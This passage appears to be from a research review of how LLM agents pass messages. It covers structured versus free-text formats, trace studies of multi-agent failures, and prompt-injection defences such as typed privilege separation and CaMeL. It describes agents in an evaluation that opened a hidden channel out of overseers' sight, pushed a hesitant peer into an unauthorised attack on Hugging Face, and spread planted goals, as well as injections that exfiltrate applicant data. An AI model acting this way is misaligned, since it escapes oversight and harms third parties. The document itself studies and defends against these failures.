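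Yet the average over all 14 models was slightly lower for code, at 77.0% against 78.6% for JSON. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 19.7 to 26.9 points lower with code because they wrote the two characters `\n` where a script needs an actual line break, and the scripts crashed. Without those three models, the averages are 82.3% for code and 78.0% for JSON. Code therefore has its own format errors, and whether it helps depends on how well the model writes it.

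Code worked better than JSON for some long lists of calls. Claude Sonnet 5 made all 100 separate calls it was asked for when it used code. In JSON it was reliable up to 70 calls, began to leave some out at 72, and failed every test at 100. GPT-5.6-Sol had no such limit in JSON, so the notation alone does not explain the failure.

The tools in these tests were stand-ins that returned the arguments they received, so the benchmark measured whether a model wrote the right calls, but not whether it could use real results. It also did not compare structure with free text, because Python functions with declared argument types are also typed interfaces. Their advantage over JSON is that a model can put many calls in one loop.

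### Moves, probabilities and full messages

When the receiver is another model rather than a software tool, a longer message might seem safer because it can include reasons. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, tested this with pairs of agents in a six-by-six maze. Each agent saw a different half of the maze. They took turns sending messages before choosing each move. A message contained a single proposed move, a probability for each possible move, or the sender's full response with its reasoning.

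In theory, probabilities can convey far more than a proposed action. Suppose that Alice and Bob must guess whether a hidden value is 1 or 0. Alice holds two clues, a and c, and Bob holds one, b, and each clue is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The chance that the value is 1 is:

0.50 + 0.20a + 0.15ab + 0.10abc

When a = +1, b = −1 and c = +1, the true chance is 45%, so 0 is the better guess. If Alice and Bob exchange only guesses, Alice starts with 1 because her own clues suggest 70%. Bob works out 55% and also says 1, as he would have if b had been +1, so Alice learns nothing and stays with 1. If Bob instead reports 55%, she can infer that b is −1, calculate 45% and switch to 0. Over all combinations of clues, exchanging only guesses leads to the worse choice a quarter of the time.

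When real models were tested in the maze, stating probabilities worked no better than stating single moves for three of the four models, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini. Shi and colleagues then trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct the probabilities, so that moves rated at 70% would be right about 70% of the time. After four rounds of messages, the models solved at least twice as many mazes with the corrected probabilities as with the raw ones.

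Much of that gain may come from the layout of the mazes. The route always ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with even odds on down and right did about as well as the correction. For GPT-5, the correction did slightly better than the rule, so it captured more than the mazes' bias toward down and right.

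The models did worst when they exchanged complete responses. The two tested this way, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, solved almost none of the mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it could see a whole maze. The messages could have included every square the sender saw, so more text did not make up for poor selection by the sender or poor use by the receiver. Shi and colleagues did not test a plain list of each agent's squares, which would have shown whether the prose or the models' choice of content caused the failures.

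### Reading what a tool returns

A format also has to work for the model that receives it. The airline's booking program may reply to the worker with thousands of lines of JSON, of which the worker needs only a few. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models real replies from services such as hotel booking and asked 1,298 questions about them. The best accuracy was about 77%, and all the models dated from 2025 or earlier.

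As the JSON grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% and Mistral Large's by 91%. When Kate and colleagues cut the replies to about a twelfth of their length by removing information that wasn't needed to answer the question, accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points. They used the known answers to decide what to keep, so this is the most such trimming could achieve.

For questions that required filtering or adding up entries, every model did better when it wrote a program to search the JSON than when it read the JSON itself. For questions that required looking up a single value, 10 of the 15 models did better by reading.

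Some of the errors came from ambiguous labels. One hotel service returned fields called "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy" for the same room, and models confused them. As with "stable" in the power-cut example, the schema did not make clear what its labels meant. In other cases the model took the right field from the wrong record, such as the floor area of a different room. The study did not present the same data in prose, so it can't show whether JSON is harder to read than an equally long description.

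The table lists the burdens on the sender and the receiver separately from the errors that a *parser*, the program that checks and reads a structured message, can catch.

| | Evidence | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing a format | An average of 3.9 points for the request and 1.6 for enforcement on six open-weight models; little or none for JSON on three newer commercial ones (Lee and colleagues) | Up to 25.3 points for enforcement on one model (*Inference for Reasoning Models*); reasoning before formatting recovers most of the loss on reasoning tasks |
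| Cost of reading a format | The best of 15 models answered about 77% of questions about JSON replies, and long replies lowered accuracy (Kate and colleagues) | No comparison with the same data in prose |
| Errors a parser can catch | Broken syntax, missing fields, values of the wrong kind and choices that are not on the list | It accepts a 180-minute meeting in place of a 30-minute one (Ray), and a value copied from the wrong record |

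## Failures recorded in running multi-agent systems

Controlled experiments isolate the effect of a format, but they don't show how often each kind of fault occurs in systems built for other purposes. Researchers study this with *traces*, the logs of every message, tool call and result in a run. In a typical trace study, people read a sample of runs, describe what went wrong, sort the descriptions into categories and define each category. They then check whether several readers independently give the same run the same labels. A trace can be thousands of lines long, so a language model usually labels the rest of the collection.

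A label records a reader's judgment about a log. Nobody repeated the run with the fault removed, so the label doesn't show that the run would otherwise have succeeded.

### Fourteen failure modes

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) is the best-known trace study. Six experts read 150 traces from five multi-agent toolkits, and their notes led to a list of 14 failure modes, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Three annotators tested the definitions on 15 traces in three rounds, revising the definitions after each round. In the final rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

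OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven toolkits. In a test against the human labels, its kappa was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and about one in six of its labels did not match theirs. Most of the systems ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or weaker models, which are well behind those of late 2026.

| Category | Failure modes, with their shares of all labels |
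|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating finished steps 15.7%; not recognising when to stop 12.4%; disobeying the task specification 11.8%; losing the conversation history 2.80%; disobeying the assigned role 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.35%) | Acting against one's own reasoning 13.2%; drifting off the task 7.40%; failing to ask for clarification 6.80%; restarting the conversation 2.20%; ignoring another agent's input 1.90%; withholding information 0.85% |
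| Checking the result (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly 9.10%; checking incompletely or not at all 8.20%; stopping too early 6.20% |

The 14 figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of the labels, not of the runs. The detailed counts confirm this. In 400 runs with two open-weight models, 327 contained a repeated step, which is already more than 15.7% of all 1,642 runs. Figures from an earlier version of the study are also still cited. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, gives 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% for the three categories.

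Three of the modes come closest to what people call ambiguity: failing to ask for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. Together they make up 9.55% of the labels, but none is ambiguity alone. MAST defines failing to ask for clarification as not requesting more information when faced with "unclear or incomplete data", which combines ambiguity with omission. Withholding is an omission by the sender, and an agent that ignores input misuses a message it has received.

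The published examples also fit their labels loosely. To illustrate the clarification mode, Cemri and colleagues describe a user who wanted five-star ratings for every song in their Spotify playlists. The Spotify agent asked a supervisor agent for an access token, the supervisor looked up the account passwords instead, and the system used a password as the token. "Access token" has only one reasonable meaning here, so a better-worded request would probably not have helped.

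In another run, a team of agents was fixing a bug in a plotting library. One of them thought of a possible solution but did not report it to the planner, and the run's label refers to this omission. Later, an agent responsible for running tests said that some output was "just an example". Although this message was clear, the planner thanked the agent for running the test and assumed that the test had passed.

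Failures given other labels could also come from ambiguity. An agent that disobeys the task specification may have chosen the wrong reading of a vague request. The study's own example of such disobedience is evidence against this explanation, however. ChatDev, a toolkit whose agents play the staff of a software company, was asked for a standard version of the word game Wordle and wrote a program with a fixed list of words. When the request explicitly ruled out a fixed list, ChatDev still wrote one and added new errors.

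How often agents ignore one another's input also depends on the model. On the same programming tasks and toolkits, they did so in 82 of 200 runs with CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023, and in 14 of 200 with the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

### What failure rates of 41% to 87% measure

Cemri and colleagues also report that the toolkits failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. They counted a run as a failure if the system did not achieve its objective, whatever the reason, so the range does not isolate the harm that natural language does between agents, although people often quote it as evidence of that harm. The range also partly reflects how hard each benchmark was, because the toolkits attempted different tasks, from writing small games to repairing real software. The study did not test any toolkit with both prose and structured messages, and one toolkit, HyperAgent, already used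 messages with two named fields, one for background and one for the request.

Multiplying the failure rate by the 9.55% would not isolate the harm either, because one run can have several labels and successful runs have them too. Agents failed to ask for clarification in 10% of ChatDev's successful runs and 5% of its failed runs. Agents withheld information only in failed runs, which Cemri and colleagues take to mean that withholding is usually fatal. But every percentage for ChatDev's failed runs is a multiple of five, which suggests that there were only about 20 failed runs, so withholding may have occurred in just one.

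The study argues in its main text that standards such as A2A will often be insufficient, because even agents from the same toolkit misjudge what other agents need to know. In an appendix, it nonetheless recommends a standard protocol on the grounds that unstructured text leads to ambiguities, but the appendix doesn't measure the ambiguities or how well a protocol reduces them.

Cemri and colleagues tested other repairs. The original ChatDev succeeded on eight of 32 programming tasks. Rewriting the role descriptions so that only senior agents could end a discussion and testers were told to look for unusual cases raised this to 11. A separate change, which kept the process going until the agent playing the chief technology officer was satisfied with the reviews, raised it from eight to 13. These gains are small, but the agents still wrote to each other in prose, so some of the failures could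 be fixed without a new format.

Ambiguity's share of recorded errors also depends on which errors a study counts. Ambiguity made up a little over a quarter of the errors in the AgentAsk logs, but AgentAsk counted only errors in messages between agents. MAST also counts faults that can occur without a message, such as endless repetition and careless checking. Even the most common failure in MAST's category for misalignment between agents, acting against one's own reasoning, can happen inside a single agent.

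Strict formats also cause failures, for which MAST has no label. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for running multi-agent methods, counts errors in AgentVerse, which begins by having a model list a set number of agents in a required layout. With a Qwen model of 14 billion parameters, 57% of the errors on competition mathematics and 53% on a test of general knowledge were format errors, where the system gave no final answer because some output had the wrong layout. The count covers one system with one fairly small model, chosen because its results stood out, so format errors may not usually be this common.

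### Debates in which the right answer was available

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which agents see nearly everything the others write. Usually three, five or seven agents first answered a question separately. In later rounds, up to five, they read each other's answers, explanations and confidence scores and could revise their own answers. All the agents ran on open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters.

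Of 7,300 tasks, which also included programming, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those lasted more than one round. A small OpenAI model summarised and labelled these longer failures. To check the labels, three people read each of 200 failed debates and first described the errors without seeing the categories. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of the study's detailed labels. The automatic labels also matched the labels the three people agreed on well, scoring 0.84 out of 1 for the detailed labels and 0.91 for the broad categories.

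The most common category, failure to recover (for example, ignoring a correction or new evidence), appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. Problems in reaching a group decision appeared in 83.4%. The 94.9% figure is less informative than it looks, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer after several rounds has, almost by definition, failed to correct an error.

For comparison, Pitre and colleagues used a model to label errors in 500 debates that ended with the right answer. Of these, 91.2% contained at least one error, and the average was 2.4 per debate. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but failures to recover appeared in 37% of successful debates and 94% of comparable failed ones. The labelling model was not told how the successful debates had ended, but its instructions for the failed ones treated them as failures, which probably widened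 the gap.

Communication faults, such as weakly challenged reasoning, were more common in successful debates (34.6%) than in failed ones (18.4%). Pitre and colleagues attribute this to the difference in instructions and advise interpreting only the largest gaps. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that communication faults distinguish failed debates from successful ones.

The clearest evidence that agents misuse complete messages comes from tracking individual answers through debates. Across the six types of task outside programming, agents that started with the right answer but were in the minority failed to change the outcome in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in 5.8%. On ethics questions, the figures were 28.8% and 1.9%. In the failed debates, the other agents saw the right answer but did not adopt it. The ethics answers were one of two labels and the general-knowledge answers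 were single letters, so a typed interface could not have made them less ambiguous.

Pitre and colleagues also compared designs that differed in one respect on the same questions:

| Change to the debate | Effect on the share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Agents can retrieve evidence | Fell from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that combine several facts |
| Seven agents instead of three | No significant change |
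| A supervisor directs the debate | No significant change, though answers switched back and forth less |
| Explicit roles, such as sceptic or verifier | No detectable effect |

Retrieval had by far the largest effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 32.7 to 43.8 points. The theory predicts this because retrieval supplies facts that the agents may lack however well they write to each other. The result for roles seems to conflict with ChatDev's gains from rewritten role descriptions, but those descriptions also changed who could end a discussion, and calling an agent a sceptic does not. Roles might matter more in teams that work through shared files or long chains of tools, which the debates did not include.

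### Reports from engineers

On GitHub's blog, Davis, a content strategist at the company, describes agents that close an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks) that another agent has just opened, or submit a change that fails a later check they did not know about. Davis blames "messy language or inconsistent JSON", in which field names and data types vary from one message to the next. The remedy also uses JSON, but with a defined schema that is enforced.

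In one of the examples, the instruction itself is ambiguous. An agent told to analyse an issue and "help the team take action" could reasonably close the issue, assign it to someone or do nothing. Davis recommends a fixed list of permitted actions, such as asking for more information or closing the issue as a duplicate. This limits what an agent can do, but the agent still has to choose the right action from the list.

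Anthropic described a similar problem in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). Its lead agent at first gave subagents short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent researched the 2021 car industry chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent write longer instructions that gave each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear limits.

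In *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), Cognition, which makes a coding agent, imagines two subagents building parts of a Flappy Bird clone. One makes a background in the style of Super Mario, and the other makes a bird that doesn't match it. Cognition attributes the mismatch to implicit decisions in each subagent's work that the other cannot see. It recommends sharing the full history of the work or using a single agent.

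These posts agree that delegation often goes wrong because the receiver lacks something, but they differ on the remedy, proposing a schema, a fuller instruction or more context. Such accounts can show that a fault occurs in a real product and, unlike a count of labels, describe its mechanism, but they cannot show how common the fault is or how much the remedy helped. Davis states that most multi-agent workflow failures come from missing structure rather than weak models, but gives no figures, and the post also promotes GitHub's own tools. Cognition's example is illustrative and does not record an actual run.

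### Messages through channels nobody designed

The failures above all happened on links that a designer had set up, but in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations communicated over a link that nobody had planned. Although OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, they shared an internal service for downloading software packages and found they could leave text there for other agents to read.

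OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first known message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Such exchanges often began when one agent noticed a note that another had saved for its own later use. OpenAI believes the behaviour generalised from training in which agents were allowed to work together. Engineers erased the messages in early July when they rebuilt the service for unrelated reasons, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

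In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July. It found that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it describes these readers as often unreliable. Its data also missed some of the communication, so the figures are approximate.

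The agents developed conventions for their messages. One request to another agent began with the word "ASK", the recipient's name and the sender's name, and METR reports that words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP acquired agreed uses. These conventions resemble KQML's performatives, but the agents settled on them without a standards body. The agents still sometimes interfered with each other, but they understood one another well enough to divide work among hundreds of participants.

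The messages show the fourth fault, instructions that a message should not carry, more often than ambiguity. Ambiguity was therefore not the main danger. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. According to OpenAI, agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

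The incident also complicates the definition of an interface. A designer may give every planned hand-off a type, but two components can still pass text through any cache, folder or memory that both can read and write.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a harmless version of this. Each run gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a place to store intermediate results, which the prompt described as part of the agent's own workspace. Nothing mentioned other agents. Two of the four tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, the first agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and multiply the sum by a value called C_A, which it did not have. The agent with the other half could work out that C_A was 39 but did not have the 34.

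Both agents, running on GPT-6 Astra, saved their half under the name used in the task. When they listed the contents of the store again, each saw a second entry, read it and submitted the correct product, 1,326. Astra's agents read each other's entries in all 50 runs, and both gave the right answer in 48. When a second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description, the agents read each other's entries and both answered correctly in all 50 runs.

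Two further tests showed that this depended on both the shared store and a routine instruction about thoroughness. When each agent had a private store but the same instructions, the two agents in a pair never both succeeded in the same run. When the agents kept the shared store but the prompt no longer told them to "check your workspace again before submitting", the number of runs in which Astra's agents read each other's entries fell from 50 to 1, in both researchers' versions.

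Among other models, Claude Haiku 4.5's agents read each other's entries in all 40 valid runs, Claude Sonnet 5's in two of 50 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in none. These differences arose mainly because some models never saved an intermediate result. The study measured whether agents used each other's entries, not whether they meant to communicate. The task also made success easy to recognise, since the entry's name matched the missing value.

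In the same run, the other two agents each had to find the eighth term of a different number sequence. Both saved their answer as `eighth_term`, so the second entry replaced the first. The first agent later read back 77 instead of its own 52, judged the stored value to be wrong and submitted 52. If it had trusted the stored value, it would have given the wrong answer. The label was ambiguous only because the two agents were sharing a store without knowing it.

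In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of the same model a message board and told them it existed, but did not tell them to use it. Each copy had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions after testing each function on only a few inputs. All five had the same functions, so they could gain by pooling their results, but they did not know this at the start.

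Several of the 13 models posted messages anyway, and stronger models tended to post more. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 35 messages per run, while GPT-6 Luna and three of the four Claude models posted none. Only three models improved substantially. Google's Gemini 4 Argon improved most, from 0.629 to 0.943, where 1 is a perfect score. In the run that Eichhorn and colleagues describe in detail, Argon's agents asked one another to hold off on testing until they had agreed on a plan, whereas Astra's agents shared results after using most of their tests. Claude Fable 5.1 mostly posted final summaries that few other agents read.

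In a version closer to the July incident, Eichhorn and colleagues removed the board and left a note in a shared folder that the instructions did not mention. The note, written as if by an invented agent, asked other agents to share their data. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrote messages in every run where they had four or eight tests per function. Luna's agents wrote none, although 149 of 150 found the note. Some of Fable's agents dismissed the note as irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy.

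When the folder was empty, no agent tried to start a conversation, whichever model it ran on. Abrahamsson and colleagues' agents wrote to an empty store, but their prompt had offered them the store for saving their work. In both studies the researchers supplied an obvious place to write or a first message, so neither study shows how often agents would find a channel without help, as OpenAI's agents did.

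## Security tests of free-text channels

Some of Fable's agents dismissed the note in the shared folder as possibly untrustworthy, but they could judge it only by its wording and location. As Freestone pointed out, an LLM receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, write this as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt and d is the data joined to it. If p is "read these reviews and book the best hotel" and a reviewer has written an instruction into d, the model reads both instructions in the same way.

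Many chat systems put markers around each part of the input, and developers train models to give the developers' instructions more weight than text that a tool returns. But this tendency is learned, and it can fail on wording the training did not cover.

### Orders that pass through another agent

Text can gain authority by passing through a second agent. In many systems, an *orchestrator* agent divides up the work and calls other agents, which treat its messages as their user's requests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked such a system to send a summary of all job applicants to someone named Julie. One agent read the applicant database, the orchestrator wrote the summary, and a notification agent sent it. They had planted in the database an instruction to also send the data to an outside address.

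Each agent had a defence that stopped it from obeying text returned by its own tools, and the planted instruction did not change what the first two agents did. But the orchestrator then put the summarised records, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request and sent the summary to both Julie and the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. The orchestrator copied the instruction without obeying it, so a component can pass on an attack that it resists itself.

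They also prove that the problem arises in any hierarchy of two or more agents where at least one tool returns untrusted text and the agents can include tool output in the instructions they send. In each such hierarchy, for at least one user request, the untrusted text will influence which tools another agent calls.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes this kind of hijacking from content spreading between agents. It cites evidence that attackers could lead an orchestrator to call unsafe agents or functions even when the individual agents resisted the malicious request. Testing each agent separately would therefore miss some of the danger.

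### Measured rates of spread

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents pass a planted goal to one another through ordinary messages. Pairs of agents met briefly, and afterwards the software wiped everything except their files. Some of the goals were actions, ranging from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. An agent counted as infected if it both carried out the action and updated its own files with directions for spreading the goal.

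The agent that started each chain infected 61% of the agents it met. Later agents infected 55% if they had saved the directions in the file included in their standing instructions, and 17% if they had saved them elsewhere. About seven in eight infected agents saved them in that file, so the average for later agents was close to 50%. At that rate, a goal spreads through a network if each infected agent meets more than two others.

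These figures are for messages that an automated search had already selected for spreading well. The results varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not spread any of the goals, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding one paragraph of warning to an agent's instructions almost stopped the spread, even when Papadopoulos and colleagues reran the search against agents that had the warning. On a simulated social network, where agents trusted messages less and other posts diluted them, the search found no message that spread well by text alone.

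Rates in other tests were often lower. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a small group chat in which one agent revealed a secret and the other two did not repeat it. When a root agent coordinated several others over A2A, one attack failed in all five trials, but it succeeded in three of five when it was repeated within a trial.

Field data reveal little about how far injections spread in practice. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) found content related to prompt injection in 1.5% of posts on a network of agents, and estimated that each mention led to 1.09 others. It calculated this as 1 ÷ (1 − f), where f is the share of agents that had mentioned the topic, about 8.6%. This formula gives a number above 1 whenever any agent has mentioned the topic, so the result is not evidence of an epidemic. The estimate also counts agents that mentioned prompt injection, whether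 or not they were infected.

### Separating the reader from the actor

One response to planted text is to have it read only by a model that can do no harm if it is fooled. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant into a *privileged* model, which takes the user's request and can use tools, and a *quarantined* model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. To summarise an email, the privileged model asks the quarantined one to write a summary and store it under a label such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model can tell the software to show `$VAR1` to the user, but it never sees the contents.

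This is enough for a summary that only the user needs to read. It does not work if the privileged model has to decide something from the contents, such as which hotel has good reviews. By June 2025 some designs allowed a little information through. Willison describes one in which a separate agent reads each file and returns only true or false for whether it is relevant.

Jacob and colleagues extended this idea in September 2025 and tested it on three applications. In *type-directed privilege separation*, the quarantined agent may return four kinds of value to the agent that acts:

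- an integer;
- a floating-point number, which is a number with a decimal part;
- a boolean, true or false;
- a choice from a fixed list that the developer has checked.

None of these can express a new command. The quarantined agent may obey a planted order to demand the user's password, but it has no field for the demand. It can return several values together, but Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists because a long list of integers could spell out a sentence letter by letter. It can also store free text under a label, as in the Dual LLM pattern. The privileged agent can send information to the quarantined one without restriction.

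### Reviews as pairs of integers

For example, the shopping agent searches an online shop, opens product pages and buys the item that best fits the user's request. The attacker writes a review containing a hidden instruction meant to make the agent leave the page and buy something else.

In the defended version, the quarantined agent reads each review and gives it two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. Software takes the median of each score across all reviews. The privileged agent receives the two medians, the number of reviews and the rest of the product page, but not the reviews.

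Suppose a product has four honest reviews, with support scores of 7, 8, 9 and 9, and one malicious review. The median is 8 if the planted text leads the quarantined agent to give that review a 0, and 9 if the agent gives it a 10. The attacker can therefore move the median by only one point and cannot issue an order. An attacker who wrote most of the reviews could move it much further.

The calendar agent arranges meetings by email and must keep the user's other appointments private. Its quarantined agent turns the other person's emails into a list of times, each chosen from a fixed set of slots. The privileged agent compares these times with the calendar, and a separate agent writes the reply. A description of the meeting goes into the calendar as hidden text. Hiding the text protects the agent making the appointment, but an instruction in the description could still reach another agent that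 later reads the calendar as free text.

The bug-fixing agent has the most complicated schema. The quarantined agent reads a report written by a member of the public, chooses a type of bug from a list, and identifies suspicious code by file number and line number. The software, not the agent, converts the file number into a name. A planner that has not seen the report uses these values to write three possible plans in prose. A judge compares the plans with the report and returns only the number of the best one, and the privileged agent then edits the code.

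| Agent and model | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it | Successful attacks without the defence | Successful attacks with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

No attack succeeded against the defence, because every attack depended on getting an instruction to the agent that acts, and the design prevents this. The success rates without the defence are less general, since each application faced only one fixed attack. Jacob and colleagues used GPT-5.2 in a later revision of the paper, and the attack success rate of 98.9% is surprisingly high for a fairly recent model. But the planted request was to create an unrelated file, and the model might have refused a request that looked more harmful.

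The shopping result is weak evidence that two integers can replace a review. The benchmark had no reviews, so Jacob and colleagues had GPT-4o write some. But the benchmark still scored purchases on whether the product matched the requested features and price, so an agent could score well without learning anything from the reviews. The calendar test is more convincing because the agent needs the other person's times, and a time fits easily into a fixed list.

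The bug-fixing agent's performance fell the most, from 123 of 180 problems solved without the defence to 81 with it. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to the detail in natural-language bug reports. A report may say, for example, that a function fails only after a user changes time zone. The schema can pass on the function's location and the label "incorrect conditional logic", but it omits the condition about the time zone, an omission like the one with the payroll schema.

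### What types let through

A typed interface blocks instructions but not false values. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could mislead the quarantined agent into returning irrelevant or wrong information. For example, a malicious bug report could point to the login code as the source of a fault that lies elsewhere. The attacker could not dictate the edit, but the privileged agent might damage working code while looking for the problem. Unintentional errors also pass through, as the wrong names in Zeng's chains did in every format.

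Some answers fit none of the permitted types. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) allows the same four types plus dates, and gives the example of a contributor's full name on a web page. No developer could list every possible name in advance. When the agent reports that typed questions cannot solve the task, the system allows a text answer but first shows the user the question, the source and the proposed answer. The user can approve, edit or reject the answer, so the protection then depends on how carefully the user reads.

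A schema gives much weaker protection when its fields hold free text. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested email assistants with 649 attacks, selected from 22,899 attempts because they had succeeded against an undefended agent. Checking JSON alone let through 4.0% of the attacks when the task was to summarise two emails and 14.2% when it was to summarise ten. The fields included a summary, which could repeat part of the attack. Dividing the tools between two agents, so that the one reading emails could not send any, let through 0.7% and 0.5% when used alone. Using both measures stopped every attack. Most of the protection therefore came from limiting what the reading agent could do.

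Designing a good schema also takes work. Jacob and colleagues did considerable testing on a separate set of bugs before settling on the fields for the bug-fixing agent, and each new application needs its own schema. Running at least two agents also costs more than running one.

### CaMeL and plans made in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on the Dual LLM pattern. The privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and uses them to write a short program in a restricted form of Python. The software that runs the program, called an interpreter, passes any untrusted text to the quarantined model and stores the results where the privileged model cannot read them. A program for the traveller might fetch the reviews of three hotels, have the quarantined model rate them, and book the hotel with the highest rating. If a review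 contains an order to email the traveller's passport number, the system does not send the email because the program has no step for doing so.

Willison credits CaMeL with addressing a flaw in the Dual LLM pattern. Under that pattern, planted text could not add a step, but it could change a value within a step, such as the address for a document the user wanted to send. CaMeL's interpreter records where each value came from and checks it against a security policy before every tool call. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the method also works with commercial models because it needs no access to the model's internals.

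The program can contain conditions, such as "book the hotel if its rating is above 4". A false rating can then determine whether the booking happens, but it cannot make the system do anything the program does not include. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *branch steering*. Typed interfaces have the same weakness, since a value can be valid but false.

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, but every agent in the job-applicant test was running it. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore wrote an extension, multi-CaMeL, that splits each message between agents into two parts. One part is an instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on tool output. The other part carries values from tools as labelled variables. The instruction can still be free prose because its source is trusted.

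CaMeL in each agent and multi-CaMeL were both tested on AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 everyday tasks such as paying bills and booking hotels, with the tools divided among several agents. Across five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the individual defences relied on boundary laundering. None of these runs used security policies, so they measured only the protection from fixing the program in advance.

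| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (excluding tasks it refused) | 1.5% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

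The attack rates are calculated over all tasks, including those that Fable refused. GPT-5.5 lost 20.6 points of task performance with multi-CaMeL, even though no attack had succeeded against it without the defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this zero success rate may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. Stronger models usually lost less performance, but not always. On a second benchmark, about maintaining industrial equipment, GPT-5.5 lost 8.0 points with multi-CaMeL and Fable lost 20.5.

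Most of the failures happened because the privileged model had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected result can add another step, while CaMeL can take only the steps it planned. In some runs, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones. The program carried on with the wrong data because the design that kept out attackers also prevented the privileged model from noticing the mistake.

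Other tests from 2026 also found that strong protection left many ordinary tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on the original AgentDojo and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that the system completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Security policies can reduce the number of completed tasks further. With them switched on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which attributes the failures to policies too strict to allow many legitimate tasks. One remedy is to allow particular exceptions, either with the user's approval or under a rule set in advance.

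The extra processing also costs money. On 17 computer-use tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports about 456,000 output tokens with CaMeL and 13,000 without a defence. The defended runs allowed up to five attempts at each task, which may explain part of the difference.

### Training models to resist

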